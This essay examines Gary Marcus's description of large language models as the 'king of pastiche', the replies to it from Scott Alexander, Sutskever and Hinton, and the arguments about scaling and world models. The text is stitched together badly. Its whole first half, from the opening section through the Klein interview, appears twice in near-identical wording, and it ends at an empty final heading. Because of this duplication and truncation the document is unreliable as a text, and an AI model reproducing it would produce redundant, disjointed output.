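# Gary Marcus's description of large language models as the "king of pastiche"

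## What Marcus claimed in December 2022 and January 2023

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, called GPT-3 and ChatGPT the "king of pastiche" in December 2022 and January 2023. A pastiche is a work that imitates the style of others. Both systems are built on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Marcus used the phrase to explain why such systems write fluent sentences that are false, and he also predicted what bigger systems would still get wrong.

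In *How come GPT can seem so brilliant one minute*, on 1 December 2022, Marcus addressed a question from a reader, Mike Ma, who asked how GPT could seem so brilliant and so stupid at the same time. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT the day before, and people were already sharing its mistakes. The linguistics blog Language Log collected the coverage of those two weeks in *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?*. Its list includes a New York Post article on how ChatGPT could finish off Google within two years, and a report that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had banned ChatGPT's answers because so many were wrong.

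Marcus's explanation depends on how an LLM produces text. Mahowald, in *GPT and Technofetishistic Egotism*, explains that the model receives some words and predicts which words are most likely to come next. The program first cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that items people use in similar ways lie close together. "Forceps" ends up near "tweezers" and far from "Tuesday". The network transforms these lists through many layers and gives every possible next token a probability. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the network's parameters, 175 billion of them in GPT-3, so that the token that actually came next in a human document gets a higher probability. Neither generation nor training includes a step that compares a finished sentence with the facts.

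### Churros as surgical instruments

The post's example is a passage about using churros, the fried dough pastries, as surgical tools. The passage includes the claims that "their compact size allows for greater precision and control during surgery" and that patients would have better outcomes. The post attributes the passage to GPT-3. Later that month, in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*, Marcus attributed it to ChatGPT, which ran on a descendant of GPT-3.

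Marcus starts with the people who wrote the training text. They live in the world and mostly write about real things, so when somebody writes that a small instrument gives a surgeon more control, there is usually such an instrument. The sentence ties a thing to a property, and Marcus calls the tie a binding. His other example is a subject, England, with the predicate of having won five Eurovision contests. (The United Kingdom enters Eurovision and England does not, so the example is itself a little loose in its bindings.)

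Embeddings make the model good at replacing a word with a synonym or a related phrase, which is why its output is rarely a straight copy. Marcus supposes that churros sit in a rough cluster of small things along with baseballs, grasshoppers and forceps. Greater surgical precision is true of some members of that cluster and absurd for the rest, but the model has no record of which is which. It therefore substitutes churros for forceps, which keeps the sentence grammatical but loses the binding between the object and its property. Marcus summarizes the process as a glorified cut and paste in which every piece is paraphrased before it is pasted.

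This explanation of the mechanism is clear enough, but it was a conjecture. Marcus wrote "presumably" about the cluster, and no one had looked inside the network to see whether churros and forceps were neighbours or whether any substitution took place.

Readers also quickly pointed out a problem with the example in the comments under Marcus's post. One noted that the system had not been asked whether the idea was realistic. Another got a similar article by telling ChatGPT that scientists had found churros to be perfect tools for home surgery and requesting a write-up with citations. When asked afterwards whether the article was fiction, ChatGPT said it was. A third reader asked directly whether a churro would work as a surgical tool, and ChatGPT said no because churros are neither sterile nor sharp enough. If the model could distinguish churros from surgical tools when asked directly, the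 absurd article is poor evidence that it had lost the binding, since it was following an instruction to write nonsense.

The same comments contain a better example, since the reader wasn't asking for fiction. The reader asked for the radius of a circle drawn around a square with sides of length 1. ChatGPT correctly used the Pythagorean theorem, but it added the squares of all four sides instead of two, got a diagonal of 2, and said the radius was equal to the diagonal. The diagonal is actually about 1.41, and the radius is half that, about 0.71. ChatGPT nevertheless drew on familiar pieces of school geometry and combined them incorrectly, as Marcus's account predicts. The same reader also asked which of two balls dropped from an aeroplane would land first if one had a parachute, and ChatGPT gave the right answer for the right reason.

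### Monkeys, typewriters and parrots

Marcus rejected luck as an answer to Mike Ma. Chance plays some part in GPT's output, but it cannot account for the fluency. Monkeys at typewriters would need billions of years to produce the churro passage, and human readers would have to sort through the rubbish. GPT steadily produces plausible prose with no one filtering it, and it almost never produces random characters or word salad.

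He attributed something close to the monkey theory to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, which is not quite fair to her published view. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of linguistic forms, but according to probabilistic information about how those forms combine. Following the statistics of human writing is nothing like a monkey typing at random. Marcus acknowledged that he and Bender agree on the main point, that the system does not understand how the world works.

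They disagree about where the good sense in the output comes from. For Bender and her co-authors, the reader supplies it. People interpret language by guessing at a speaker's beliefs and intentions, even when there is no speaker, so the coherence lies "in the eye of the beholder". Marcus attributes more of it to the text itself. The fragments came from people who meant something by them, and related fragments often do belong together, so a recombination has a fair chance of being true. The two accounts also suggest different remedies. The parrots paper argues that training only on linguistic form gives a model no access to meaning, while Marcus thinks the machine lacks a particular kind of machinery that engineers could build.

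### A network that could copy even numbers and not odd ones

Marcus had been writing about that machinery for over twenty years. In the post he complains that GPT never fully learns abstract relationships, such as the rule that, for all countries A and B, if A has won more games than B, then A is the better candidate for having won the most. He refers the reader to his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, whose central claim was that standard neural networks have trouble with rules of this kind.

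The book's best-known example is small enough to work by hand. In the third chapter, *Relations between Variables*, Marcus gives four training items in which the output repeats the input, and then a test.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1010 | 1010 |
| Training | 0100 | 0100 |
| Training | 1110 | 1110 |
| Training | 0000 | 0000 |
| Test, usual human answer | 1111 | 1111 |
| Test, usual network answer | 1111 | 1110 |

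The training items are all even when read as binary numbers, because the last digit is always 0. People see the rule "copy the input" and apply it to 1111 without hesitation. Marcus trained a multilayer perceptron, a simple network of input, hidden and output units, only on inputs ending in 0. The network then gave 0 as the last digit whatever the input was.

The learning rule explains this. Backpropagation, the standard method of training, changes the weight of a connection by an amount proportional to δ × a, where a is the activation of the unit the connection comes from and δ is an error signal at the unit it goes to. In training the last input digit is always 0, so a = 0 and the connections leaving that input never change. The weights feeding the last output digit change only in response to that digit's own error. Its target was always 0, so it learns to stay at 0, regardless of what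 the other three outputs have learned about copying. Marcus added that the network had made no mathematical error. The probability of a final 1 in the training data is exactly zero, and the network extends that pattern, whereas a person extends a different one.

Training the last input unit on a different task first did not help either. Marcus trained a second network to invert all sixteen four-digit binary inputs (1110 becomes 0001), and then to copy only the even ones. It still failed to copy 1111. Marcus (2020) reports in *The Next Decade in AI* that adding or enlarging hidden layers makes no difference.

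The claim is narrower than the post suggests. It covers multilayer perceptrons that spread one variable over several units and learn by backpropagation or a similarly local rule. A network with one unit per variable can copy new numbers correctly, and Marcus wrote in the 2001 chapter that the statement "multilayer perceptrons cannot represent rules" is false. He thought networks that spread a variable over several units could not reliably learn a rule from examples covering only part of its range. His remedy was symbol manipulation, which uses variables such as x, bindings that give x a value, and operations that work the same way for every value. GPT-3 is a transformer, a later design in which units called attention heads carry information between positions in the text, so the proof about perceptrons does not automatically apply to it.

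Later research has tested the point directly, with a task Marcus made famous. In 1999 he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of syllables in an ABA pattern (ga na ga) or an ABB pattern, and found that the infants could tell the patterns apart in syllables they had never heard. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the same two patterns to Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. After seeing two complete examples made of arbitrary tokens, the model completed a third correctly 95% of the time. Although nobody had designed the network to bind variables, the researchers found attention heads that do so. Some turn tokens into something like the variables A and B, others predict which variable comes next, and a last group looks up the token bound to that variable.

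In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to see where such mechanisms come from. They swapped the internal marker for "A" with the one for "B" and counted how often the answer flipped to the one the other rule would give. The answer almost never flipped in networks trained on 200 examples and always flipped in those trained on 100,000. The variety of the data mattered far more than the design of the network, and even plain multilayer perceptrons developed the same signatures.

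These experiments are evidence against the view that ordinary networks cannot learn rules through ordinary training, but they don't overturn the even-and-odd result. In Marcus's experiment, the last digit had never been a 1 in training, whereas the networks in these experiments had seen every token in some role. They also needed a hundred thousand examples, while infants needed two minutes of listening. And Marcus can fairly point out that the networks had formed symbols, which he had always said abstraction needs.

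### From cutting and pasting to the Klein interview

Marcus used the image of cutting and pasting before he used the word pastiche. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis described GPT-3's work as "something like a massive act of cutting and pasting", stitching together variations on text it had seen. In one of their examples, somebody with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis argued that it wrote this because sentences about being unable to smell a drink, and drinking it anyway, tend to end that way in print. When they recast the problem as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 chose the right answer. They took this as a sign of unreliability, since nobody could know in advance which wording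 would work.

In January 2023 Marcus repeated the phrase on the podcast of Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist. Critics attacked the interview in an online thread the same month. *A skeptical take on the AI revolution* (Bownds, 2023) includes extracts from the transcript. Marcus told Klein that, "to a first approximation," the system underlying ChatGPT "is cutting and pasting things". He added that there is a template aspect, in which the system is given A and B in a sequence, finds something that looks like each, and puts them together. He said this produces good poems but also errors, because the system does not fully understand what connects A and B.

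Klein asked, "aren't human beings also kings of pastiche?" He said that if someone asked him about the Buddhist concept of emptiness, which he did not really understand, his answer would mostly be an average of things he had read, put into his own words.

Marcus replied that averaging is not the same as pastiche. He said that for many of the things people talk about, though "not all of them", they have an internal model of something in the world and are not just mimicking. He was building a model of Klein as they spoke and trying to keep it up to date. In his 2020 paper he had compared such a model to the one inside a video game, which tracks where a character is and what it is carrying as play goes on. (He gave a fuller definition in 2025.) GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, lacked such a model. Given a prompt in which somebody had dropped clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them,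 it placed the clothes "at my mom's house".

I think the "not all of them" gives Klein more than Marcus seems to notice.

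## What Marcus claimed in December 2022 and January 2023

In December 2022 and January 2023, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, called large language models (LLMs) the "king of pastiche." LLMs, the technology behind ChatGPT, are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. A pastiche is a work that imitates the style of others. Marcus used the phrase to explain why such systems write fluent sentences that turn out to be false, and he also predicted what bigger systems would still get wrong.

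On 1 December 2022, in *How come GPT can seem so brilliant one minute*, Marcus addressed a question from a reader, Mike Ma, about how GPT could seem so brilliant and so stupid at the same time. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT the day before, and people were already sharing its mistakes. The linguistics blog Language Log, in *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?*, collected coverage from those two weeks, including a New York Post article on how ChatGPT could finish off Google within two years and a report that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had banned ChatGPT for constantly giving wrong answers.

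Marcus's explanation depends on how an LLM produces text. Mahowald's *GPT and Technofetishistic Egotism* explains that the model receives some words and predicts which words are most likely to come next. The program cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers. Tokens that people use in similar ways have embeddings that lie close together, so "forceps" is near "tweezers" and far from "Tuesday". The network transforms these lists through many layers and gives every possible next token a probability. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the network's parameters, 175 billion of them in GPT-3, so that the token that really came next in some human document gets a higher probability, and neither training nor generation includes a step that compares a finished sentence with the facts.

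### Churros as surgical instruments

The post's example is a passage about using churros, the fried dough pastries, as surgical tools. The system wrote that "their compact size allows for greater precision and control during surgery" and that patients would have better outcomes. The post attributes the passage to GPT-3, but later that month, in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*, Marcus attributed it to ChatGPT, which ran on a descendant of GPT-3.

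Marcus's account begins with the people who wrote the training text. They live in the world and mostly write about real things, so when somebody writes that a small instrument gives a surgeon more control, there is usually such an instrument. The sentence ties a thing to a property, and Marcus calls the tie a binding. His other example is a subject, England, with the predicate of having won five Eurovision contests. (The United Kingdom enters Eurovision and England does not, so the example is itself a little loose in its bindings.)

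Embeddings make the model good at swapping a word for a synonym or a related phrase, so its output is often a paraphrase rather than a copy. But Marcus supposes that churros sit in a rough cluster of small things along with baseballs, grasshoppers and forceps. The claim of greater surgical precision is true of some members of that cluster and absurd for the rest, and the model doesn't distinguish between them. It therefore puts churros in the place of forceps, which loses the binding but keeps the grammar. Marcus summarizes the process as a glorified cut and paste in which every piece is paraphrased before it is pasted.

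Marcus's proposed mechanism was a conjecture. He wrote "presumably" about the cluster, and the post gives no evidence from inside the network that churros and forceps were neighbours or that any substitution took place.

Readers quickly challenged the example in the comments under Marcus's post. One pointed out that nobody had asked the system whether the idea was realistic. Another got a similar article by telling ChatGPT that scientists had found churros to be perfect tools for home surgery and asking for a write-up with citations. When this reader then asked whether the article was fiction, the reply was yes. A third asked whether a churro would work as a surgical tool, and the reply was that churros are neither sterile nor sharp enough. If the model could distinguish churros from scalpels when asked, the absurd article is poor evidence of a lost binding, because ChatGPT was following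 an instruction to write nonsense.

The same comments contain a better example, in which nobody had asked for fiction. A reader asked for the radius of a circle drawn around a square with sides of length 1. ChatGPT correctly brought in the Pythagorean theorem, but then added up the squares of all four sides instead of two, got a diagonal of 2, and said the radius was equal to the diagonal. (The radius is half the diagonal, about 0.71.) ChatGPT used pieces of school geometry but attached them to the wrong things, which is what Marcus's account predicts. The same reader also asked which of two balls dropped from an aeroplane would land first if one had a parachute, and ChatGPT got that right, with the right reason.

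### Monkeys, typewriters and parrots

Marcus rejected luck as an answer to Mike Ma. He argued that chance plays some part in GPT's output but cannot account for its fluency. Monkeys at typewriters would need billions of years to produce the churro passage, and human readers would have to sort through the rubbish to find it. GPT steadily produces plausible prose with no one filtering it, and it almost never produces random characters or word salad.

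He attributed something close to the monkey theory to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, which is not quite fair to her published view. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of linguistic forms, but according to probabilistic information about how those forms combine. Such a process follows the statistics of human writing, which a monkey would not do. As Marcus acknowledged, he and Bender agree on the main point, that the system does not understand how the world works.

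Marcus differs from "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" on where the good sense in the output comes from. The paper attributes it to the reader. People interpret language by guessing at a speaker's beliefs and intentions, even when there is no speaker, so the coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". Marcus attributes more of it to the text itself. The fragments came from people who meant something by them, and related fragments often do belong together, so a recombination has a fair chance of being true. The two explanations also suggest different remedies. The paper argues that training data made only of linguistic form gives a model no access to meaning, while Marcus thinks the model lacks a particular kind of machinery that engineers could build.

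### A network that could copy even numbers and not odd ones

In the post, Marcus complains that GPT never fully masters abstract relationships, such as the rule that, for all countries A and B, if A has won more games than B, then A is the better candidate for having won the most. He had been writing about this subject for over twenty years, and he refers the reader to his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, whose central claim was that standard neural networks have trouble with rules of this kind.

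Marcus gives an example small enough to work by hand in *Relations between Variables*, the book's third chapter. It has four training items in which the output repeats the input, followed by a test.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1010 | 1010 |
| Training | 0100 | 0100 |
| Training | 1110 | 1110 |
| Training | 0000 | 0000 |
| Test, usual human answer | 1111 | 1111 |
| Test, usual network answer | 1111 | 1110 |

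Marcus trained a multilayer perceptron, a simple network of input, hidden and output units, to copy its input. The training inputs all ended in 0, so they were even when read as binary numbers. People who see these examples infer the rule "copy the input" and apply it to 1111 without hesitation. The network gave 0 as the last digit whatever the input was.

The reason is the learning rule. Backpropagation, the standard training method, changes a connection's weight in proportion to δ × a, where a is the activation of the unit the connection comes from and δ is an error signal at the unit it goes to. In training, the last input digit is always 0, so a = 0 and the connections leaving that input never change. The weights feeding the last output digit change only in response to that digit's own error. Its target is always 0, so it learns to stay at 0, unaffected by what the other three outputs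 learn about copying. Marcus added that the network had made no mathematical error. The probability of a final 1 in the training data is zero, and the network extends that pattern, whereas a person extends a different one.

Training the last input unit on both 0s and 1s in another task did not help either. Marcus trained a second network to invert all sixteen four-digit binary inputs (1110 becomes 0001), and then to copy only the even ones. It still failed to copy 1111. Marcus reports in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) that extra or larger hidden layers make no difference.

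The claim is narrower than the post suggests. It covers multilayer perceptrons that spread one variable over several units and learn by backpropagation or a similarly local rule. A network with a single unit per variable copies new numbers correctly, and in the 2001 chapter Marcus rejects the claim that multilayer perceptrons cannot represent rules. He thought that networks with several units per variable lacked a dependable way to learn a rule from part of its range. His remedy was symbol manipulation, which uses variables such as x, bindings that give x a value, and operations that work the same way for every value. GPT-3 is a transformer, a later design in which components called attention heads carry information between positions in the text, so the argument about perceptrons does not automatically apply to it.

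Later researchers took up the point with a task Marcus had used. In 1999 he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of syllables in an ABA pattern (ga na ga) or an ABB pattern, and found that the infants could tell the patterns apart in syllables they had not heard before. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave the same two patterns to Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. After seeing two complete examples made of arbitrary tokens, the model finished a third correctly 95% of the time. The researchers found that attention heads inside the model carry out variable binding, which nobody had designed the network to do. Some heads turn tokens into something like the variables A and B, others predict which variable comes next, and a last group looks up the token bound to that variable.

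Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to see where such mechanisms come from. They swapped the internal marker for "A" with the one for "B" and counted how often the answer flipped to the one the other rule would give. The answer almost never flipped in networks trained on 200 examples but always did in those trained on 100,000. The variety of the data mattered far more than the design of the network, and even plain multilayer perceptrons developed the same signatures.

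This counts against the view that ordinary networks cannot learn rules through ordinary training, but it doesn't overturn the even-and-odd result. In Marcus's experiment, the last digit was never a 1 in training, while the tokens in these experiments were familiar in some role. The networks also needed a hundred thousand examples, while infants needed only two minutes of listening. And Marcus can fairly point out that the networks developed something that looked like symbols, which he had always argued abstraction needs.

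### From cutting and pasting to the Klein interview

Marcus had used the cut-and-paste image before the post. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), which he wrote for MIT Technology Review with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, described GPT-3's work as "something like a massive act of cutting and pasting", stitching together variations on text it had seen. In one of their examples, someone with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis attributed this to sentences in print about drinking something despite being unable to smell it, which they said often end that way. GPT-3 gave the right answer when a longer prompt recast the problem as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. They took this as a sign of unreliability, since nobody could know in advance which wording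 would work.

In January 2023 Marcus repeated the phrase on the podcast of Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist. Critics attacked the interview in an online thread the same month. *A skeptical take on the AI revolution* (Bownds, 2023) includes extracts from the transcript. Marcus told Klein that, "to a first approximation," the system underlying ChatGPT "is cutting and pasting things". He said the process also has a template aspect, in which the system, given A and B in a sequence, finds something that looks like each and puts them together. According to Marcus, this produces cool poems but also errors, because the system does not fully understand what connects A and B.

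Klein asked, "aren't human beings also kings of pastiche?" He said that if someone asked him about the Buddhist concept of emptiness, which he did not really understand, his answer would mostly be an average of things he had read and heard, put in his own words.

Marcus replied that averaging is not the same as pastiche. He said that for many of the things people talk about, though "not all of them", they have an internal model of something in the world and are not just mimicking. As they spoke, he said, he was building a model of Klein and trying to keep it up to date. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus had compared such a model to the one inside a video game, which keeps track of where a character is and what it is carrying. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, lacked such a model. Given a story about clothes left at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected, it placed them "at my mom's house".

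Marcus concedes a good deal to Klein when he says "not all of them." Someone who understands emptiness and someone who is bluffing might write the same paragraph about it, so pastiche alone cannot show whether the writer has a model of the subject.

### What would count against him

So the phrase combines claims that need separate evidence. The claim about text is that LLM output consists of recombined and paraphrased training text. Finding few copied words in the output cannot refute it, because Marcus allows for paraphrase. Correct output whose content nobody had written down in any wording, such as the solution to a previously unsolved problem, would count against it. A defender could still make the template "something like A followed by something like B" abstract enough to fit that output, but if it is abstract enough to cover every sentence anyone has ever written, the claim no longer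 rules anything out.

Marcus's world-model claim is that LLMs have no internal model of what the text is about. Answers alone can't settle this, because a large enough store of phrases might produce good ones, and people with good models still make mistakes. Strong evidence against the claim would be a state inside the network that tracks the situation in the text, changes when the situation changes, and alters the answer in the right way when an experimenter manipulates it.

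Marcus told Klein that bigger networks approximate the sound of language better and better, but that because of the missing model, more data and larger networks will not by themselves bring truthfulness and reliability. In his December essay on GPT-4, he allowed that scaling would prove useful, "but only to a point", and predicted that GPT-4 would remain a "turbocharged pastiche generator". His claim about scaling would fail if a larger network of the same design became dependably accurate. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, from June 2022, Marcus wrote that LLMs without added symbolic systems are inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world, and that he could retire if this ever changed. A Hacker News commenter, darawk, quotes him promising to post a video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3 could follow whole novels and films and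 answer subtle questions about the characters.

The words "just bigger" make the test's result hard to interpret, because developers also change how they train their models and connect them to search engines and other programs. A later system could pass the test easily, and people could still disagree about whether its size was the reason.

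## The replies from people who expected scaling to work

People who expected bigger models to do better mostly accepted Marcus's examples of failure but disagreed with him about what the examples showed. That argument began six months before he wrote about pastiche. In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander reported in *My Bet* that he had asked a newer version of GPT-3 questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2 and the original GPT-3.

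The newer model correctly answered between five and seven of nine questions that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. Alexander gave it 4.5 out of 6 on questions that the first GPT-3 had failed. When asked how many trophies are on a table after one is added to two, GPT-2 had answered five, while the newer model answered three. In the newer model's continuation of a story about someone drinking cranberry and grape juice, the drinker no longer died. Alexander also tried similar questions of his own, in case OpenAI had patched Marcus's examples by hand, and concluded that it hadn't.

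He acknowledged that a run of fixes does not prove Marcus wrong, because programmers could fix every complaint about ELIZA, an early chatbot, and still have nothing like human intelligence. But the fixes do mean that none of the failures on Marcus's lists marked a limit on what language models can do.

Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only questions that earlier models got wrong, so his method could show improvement but not decline. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran 80 of their examples and got a success rate of 50%, up from 45% in 2020. Some answers had got worse, though. When asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 answered seven in 2020 but five in the rerun.

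The objection is fair, but the retest is weak evidence too. With 80 questions, a score typically varies by five or six points through luck. Davis and Marcus also marked the answers themselves, and they were strict. One prompt describes a diner with cold tomato soup and no spoon. GPT-3 suggested asking the waiter for a spoon or, if there were none, a fork or a straw, and they failed the answer because of the fork. They did report that the really bizarre answers had become much rarer.

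### A five-year-old, a dream and some bets

Marcus replied that the specific examples had improved but the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world", had not. He offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis could find lots of failures in GPT-4's physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day, provided that it had basically the same architecture as GPT-3 and more data, and that OpenAI gave them unrestricted access. Alexander declined because he expected Marcus and Davis to succeed.

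Alexander disputed that silly mistakes imply a missing world model. He put Marcus's questions to a local five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. If these were the fifteen questions from his first post, the child got 11 right and GPT-3 got 9.5. A five-year-old isn't missing a part of the brain that adults have. Alexander also recalled a dream in which his bride didn't turn up, so he married a friend to avoid disappointing the guests, which made perfect sense to him in the dream.

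His own theory was that brains start by predicting simple patterns and build up layers of abstraction to predict them better. Some of the deepest layers end up looking like logic or a world model, so enough pattern-matching can produce a world model without one being built in. He pointed out that when one area of the brain dies, another can often take over, which suggests that the areas don't start out very different. He also thought the few million years between chimpanzees and humans were long enough for evolution to enlarge the brain but too short to redesign it. He was "close to 50-50" on whether the theory was true.

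The child's score does refute the inference in its simple form, but a single score cannot show that GPT-3 had a world model. Marcus later said, in a reply to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that many different mechanisms can cause the same error. He meant that a chatbot's mistakes need not have the same causes as a person's, but the principle also counts against his own inference.

Alexander ended with five predictions, and Marcus answered each one in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* AGI here means artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities.

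| Prediction | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a deep-learning language model appears that Marcus admits is significantly better | 97% | Basically agrees |
| Before 2030, one makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Calls "deep-learning-based" too vague |
| The first AGI most people accept descends from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Calls "descendant" too soft |
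| As above, and nobody had to add symbolic systems of the kind Marcus favours | 66% | 20% |
| It needed no further paradigm shift at all | 40% | 10% |

Marcus accepted the last two as bets. Their estimates were closer than the tone of the exchange suggests, since Alexander, the supposed believer in scaling, thought it more likely than not that AGI would take a paradigm shift. They differed widely on whether AGI would use symbols, which Marcus put at 80%. Alexander's fourth prediction includes his third, so he left 24% for an AGI that descends from deep learning and has symbols added, plus some part of the 10% for an AGI of another kind.

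Alexander's case for scaling rested on very few points. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, GPT-3 had about 100 billion, and he guessed 100 trillion for the brain, a guess he called irresponsible. GPT-3 reasoned better than GPT-2, and he saw no reason why the improvement should stop short of human level. Marcus cited BIG-bench, a collection of tests by 442 authors, in which some abilities improved with model size and others did not. He also denied ever claiming to have proof, and said the failures of very expensive systems were evidence that researchers should seriously consider alternatives.

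The terms of the bets were still imprecise. Marcus would count it as a paradigm shift if an LLM became one component of a larger system with a memory for symbolic statements. A reader asked whether a transformer with an external memory, which already existed, would qualify.

Alexander did make one bet that year, for $100 with a commenter, on whether image generators would learn to follow instructions such as drawing a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right. Three years later, he declared victory in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Marcus granted in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won on the specifics, but disputed that AI had mastered the general skill of building wholes out of parts.

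### The thread of 7 January 2023

Klein had objected that people make pastiche too. In a Twitter thread on 7 January 2023, a user replying to the Klein interview argued instead that Marcus was describing machines from two years earlier. Marcus had told Klein that the systems were basically autocomplete, and the user answered that this was true of GPT-3 in 2020 but that developers had since added a second kind of training.

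In that training, people rate a model's answers. A second network learns to predict the ratings, and its scores are used to steer the model towards answers that people would like. OpenAI used less than 2% as much computing for this stage as for the original training, along with tens of thousands of human labels and demonstrations. Its testers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The thread's author expected the training to make models truthful, because people give wrong answers low ratings, and added that ChatGPT was already "usually right when used earnestly".

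This weakens "autocomplete" as a description of the finished product. But it is an odd answer to the scaling claim, since Marcus had said that size alone would not be enough, and here a small model with better training beat one more than a hundred times larger. The point about truth holds only as far as the raters can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and they may well give a good mark to a fluent invention about something obscure.

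Marcus replied in October 2023 with two fluent inventions. ChatGPT had written that he kept a pet chicken named Henrietta, but he has no pet chicken, nor a pet of any other kind with that name. The other came from Microsoft's Bing, after the US House of Representatives removed Kevin McCarthy as Speaker. In Bing's account Liz Cheney had become the new Speaker by 220 votes to 215, and Jim Jordan had lost. The House had not yet held a vote, and Cheney was no longer a member. Marcus counted at least seven falsehoods. (He also wrote that Cheney wasn't even eligible, then added a note that perhaps she was.)

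Two answers chosen for being terrible don't show how often such answers occur, and a system that is usually right can still make things up. But they do show that the problem was not limited to older models, as the thread had suggested. The Bing answer was also detailed enough that someone who wasn't following the news might have believed it.

### Sutskever on what prediction requires

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, had a more basic objection to the idea that predicting text is shallow. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Text has statistical regularities because the people who wrote it have thoughts and feelings and describe a world that behaves in certain ways. To compress those regularities, Sutskever argued, a network has to learn what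 produces them. He thought such a network could even go beyond its sources by predicting what an imaginary person with far greater insight would say.

The argument is strong for subjects like multiplication, where good enough prediction requires more than a store of phrases. There are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, and human writing can include only a tiny fraction of their products. A network that reliably predicted the digits after the equals sign would have to calculate them, because it could not look them up or paraphrase them.

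But the argument applies only to a network that predicts well enough, and it doesn't show that any real network does. Training rewards average success over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. In a report on the election of a Speaker, the winner's name is a few tokens among hundreds, so a network can score well overall and still get the name wrong. People also write plenty of things that are false, and a perfect predictor of human text would reproduce those too.

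Marcus objects that a network can fit its data without learning what produced it. He told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that LLMs approximate the function of how humans use language extremely well, but that approximating a function is different from learning it. His network that copied only even numbers had matched its training data and still missed the rule. Sutskever's argument is a reason to expect very good prediction to produce a world model, but establishing whether a particular LLM has one requires examining its internals.

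In the same interview, Patel asked what the reason would be if LLMs had created little economic value by 2030. Sutskever thought this unlikely, but said the reason would be unreliability, because people would still have to double-check everything. Marcus's complaint is very similar.

By November 2025 he had moved closer still. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a second interview with Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that he did not believe a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, yet does worse in a later career than a gifted classmate who practised for 100. Sutskever still described training text as the whole world "as projected by people onto text", so he still held the idea behind the prediction argument, but he had lost confidence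 that more of the same training would be enough.

### Hinton on the word itself

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks did much to make LLMs possible, answered the pastiche description in a talk, apparently given in Toronto in October 2023. Marcus transcribed the remark in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*. Hinton said LLMs "don't pastiche together text that they've read on the web", because they store no text, only weights. He added that people confabulate all the time, and offered Marcus's account of neural networks as an example.

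Marcus answered that he had always meant pastiche as an analogy and had never said that networks literally keep their training texts. His words to Klein, "to a first approximation", support this. He added that LLMs do sometimes reproduce long passages from their training data. As for Henrietta, he found that an illustrator named Gary Oswalt had worked on a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*, and suggested that the network had mixed up fragments about two Garys. That would be a clear case of pastiche, but as with the churros, this is a guess about what happened inside the network.

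Stephen Downes (2024), a Canadian writer, defended Hinton with a toy example. A simple network of word connections, given the sentences "Mary had a little lamb" and "What a nice lamb", can produce "Mary had a nice lamb" without keeping a copy of either. Downes concluded that cut and paste doesn't describe this process, "not even as an analogy", but his example seems to support the analogy. The network stores only connections, as Hinton said, but its new sentence is still made of pieces of the two old ones. Hinton's remark is about how a network stores what it has learned, so it doesn't refute Marcus's claim about the text a network produces.

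### How the lists of failures fared

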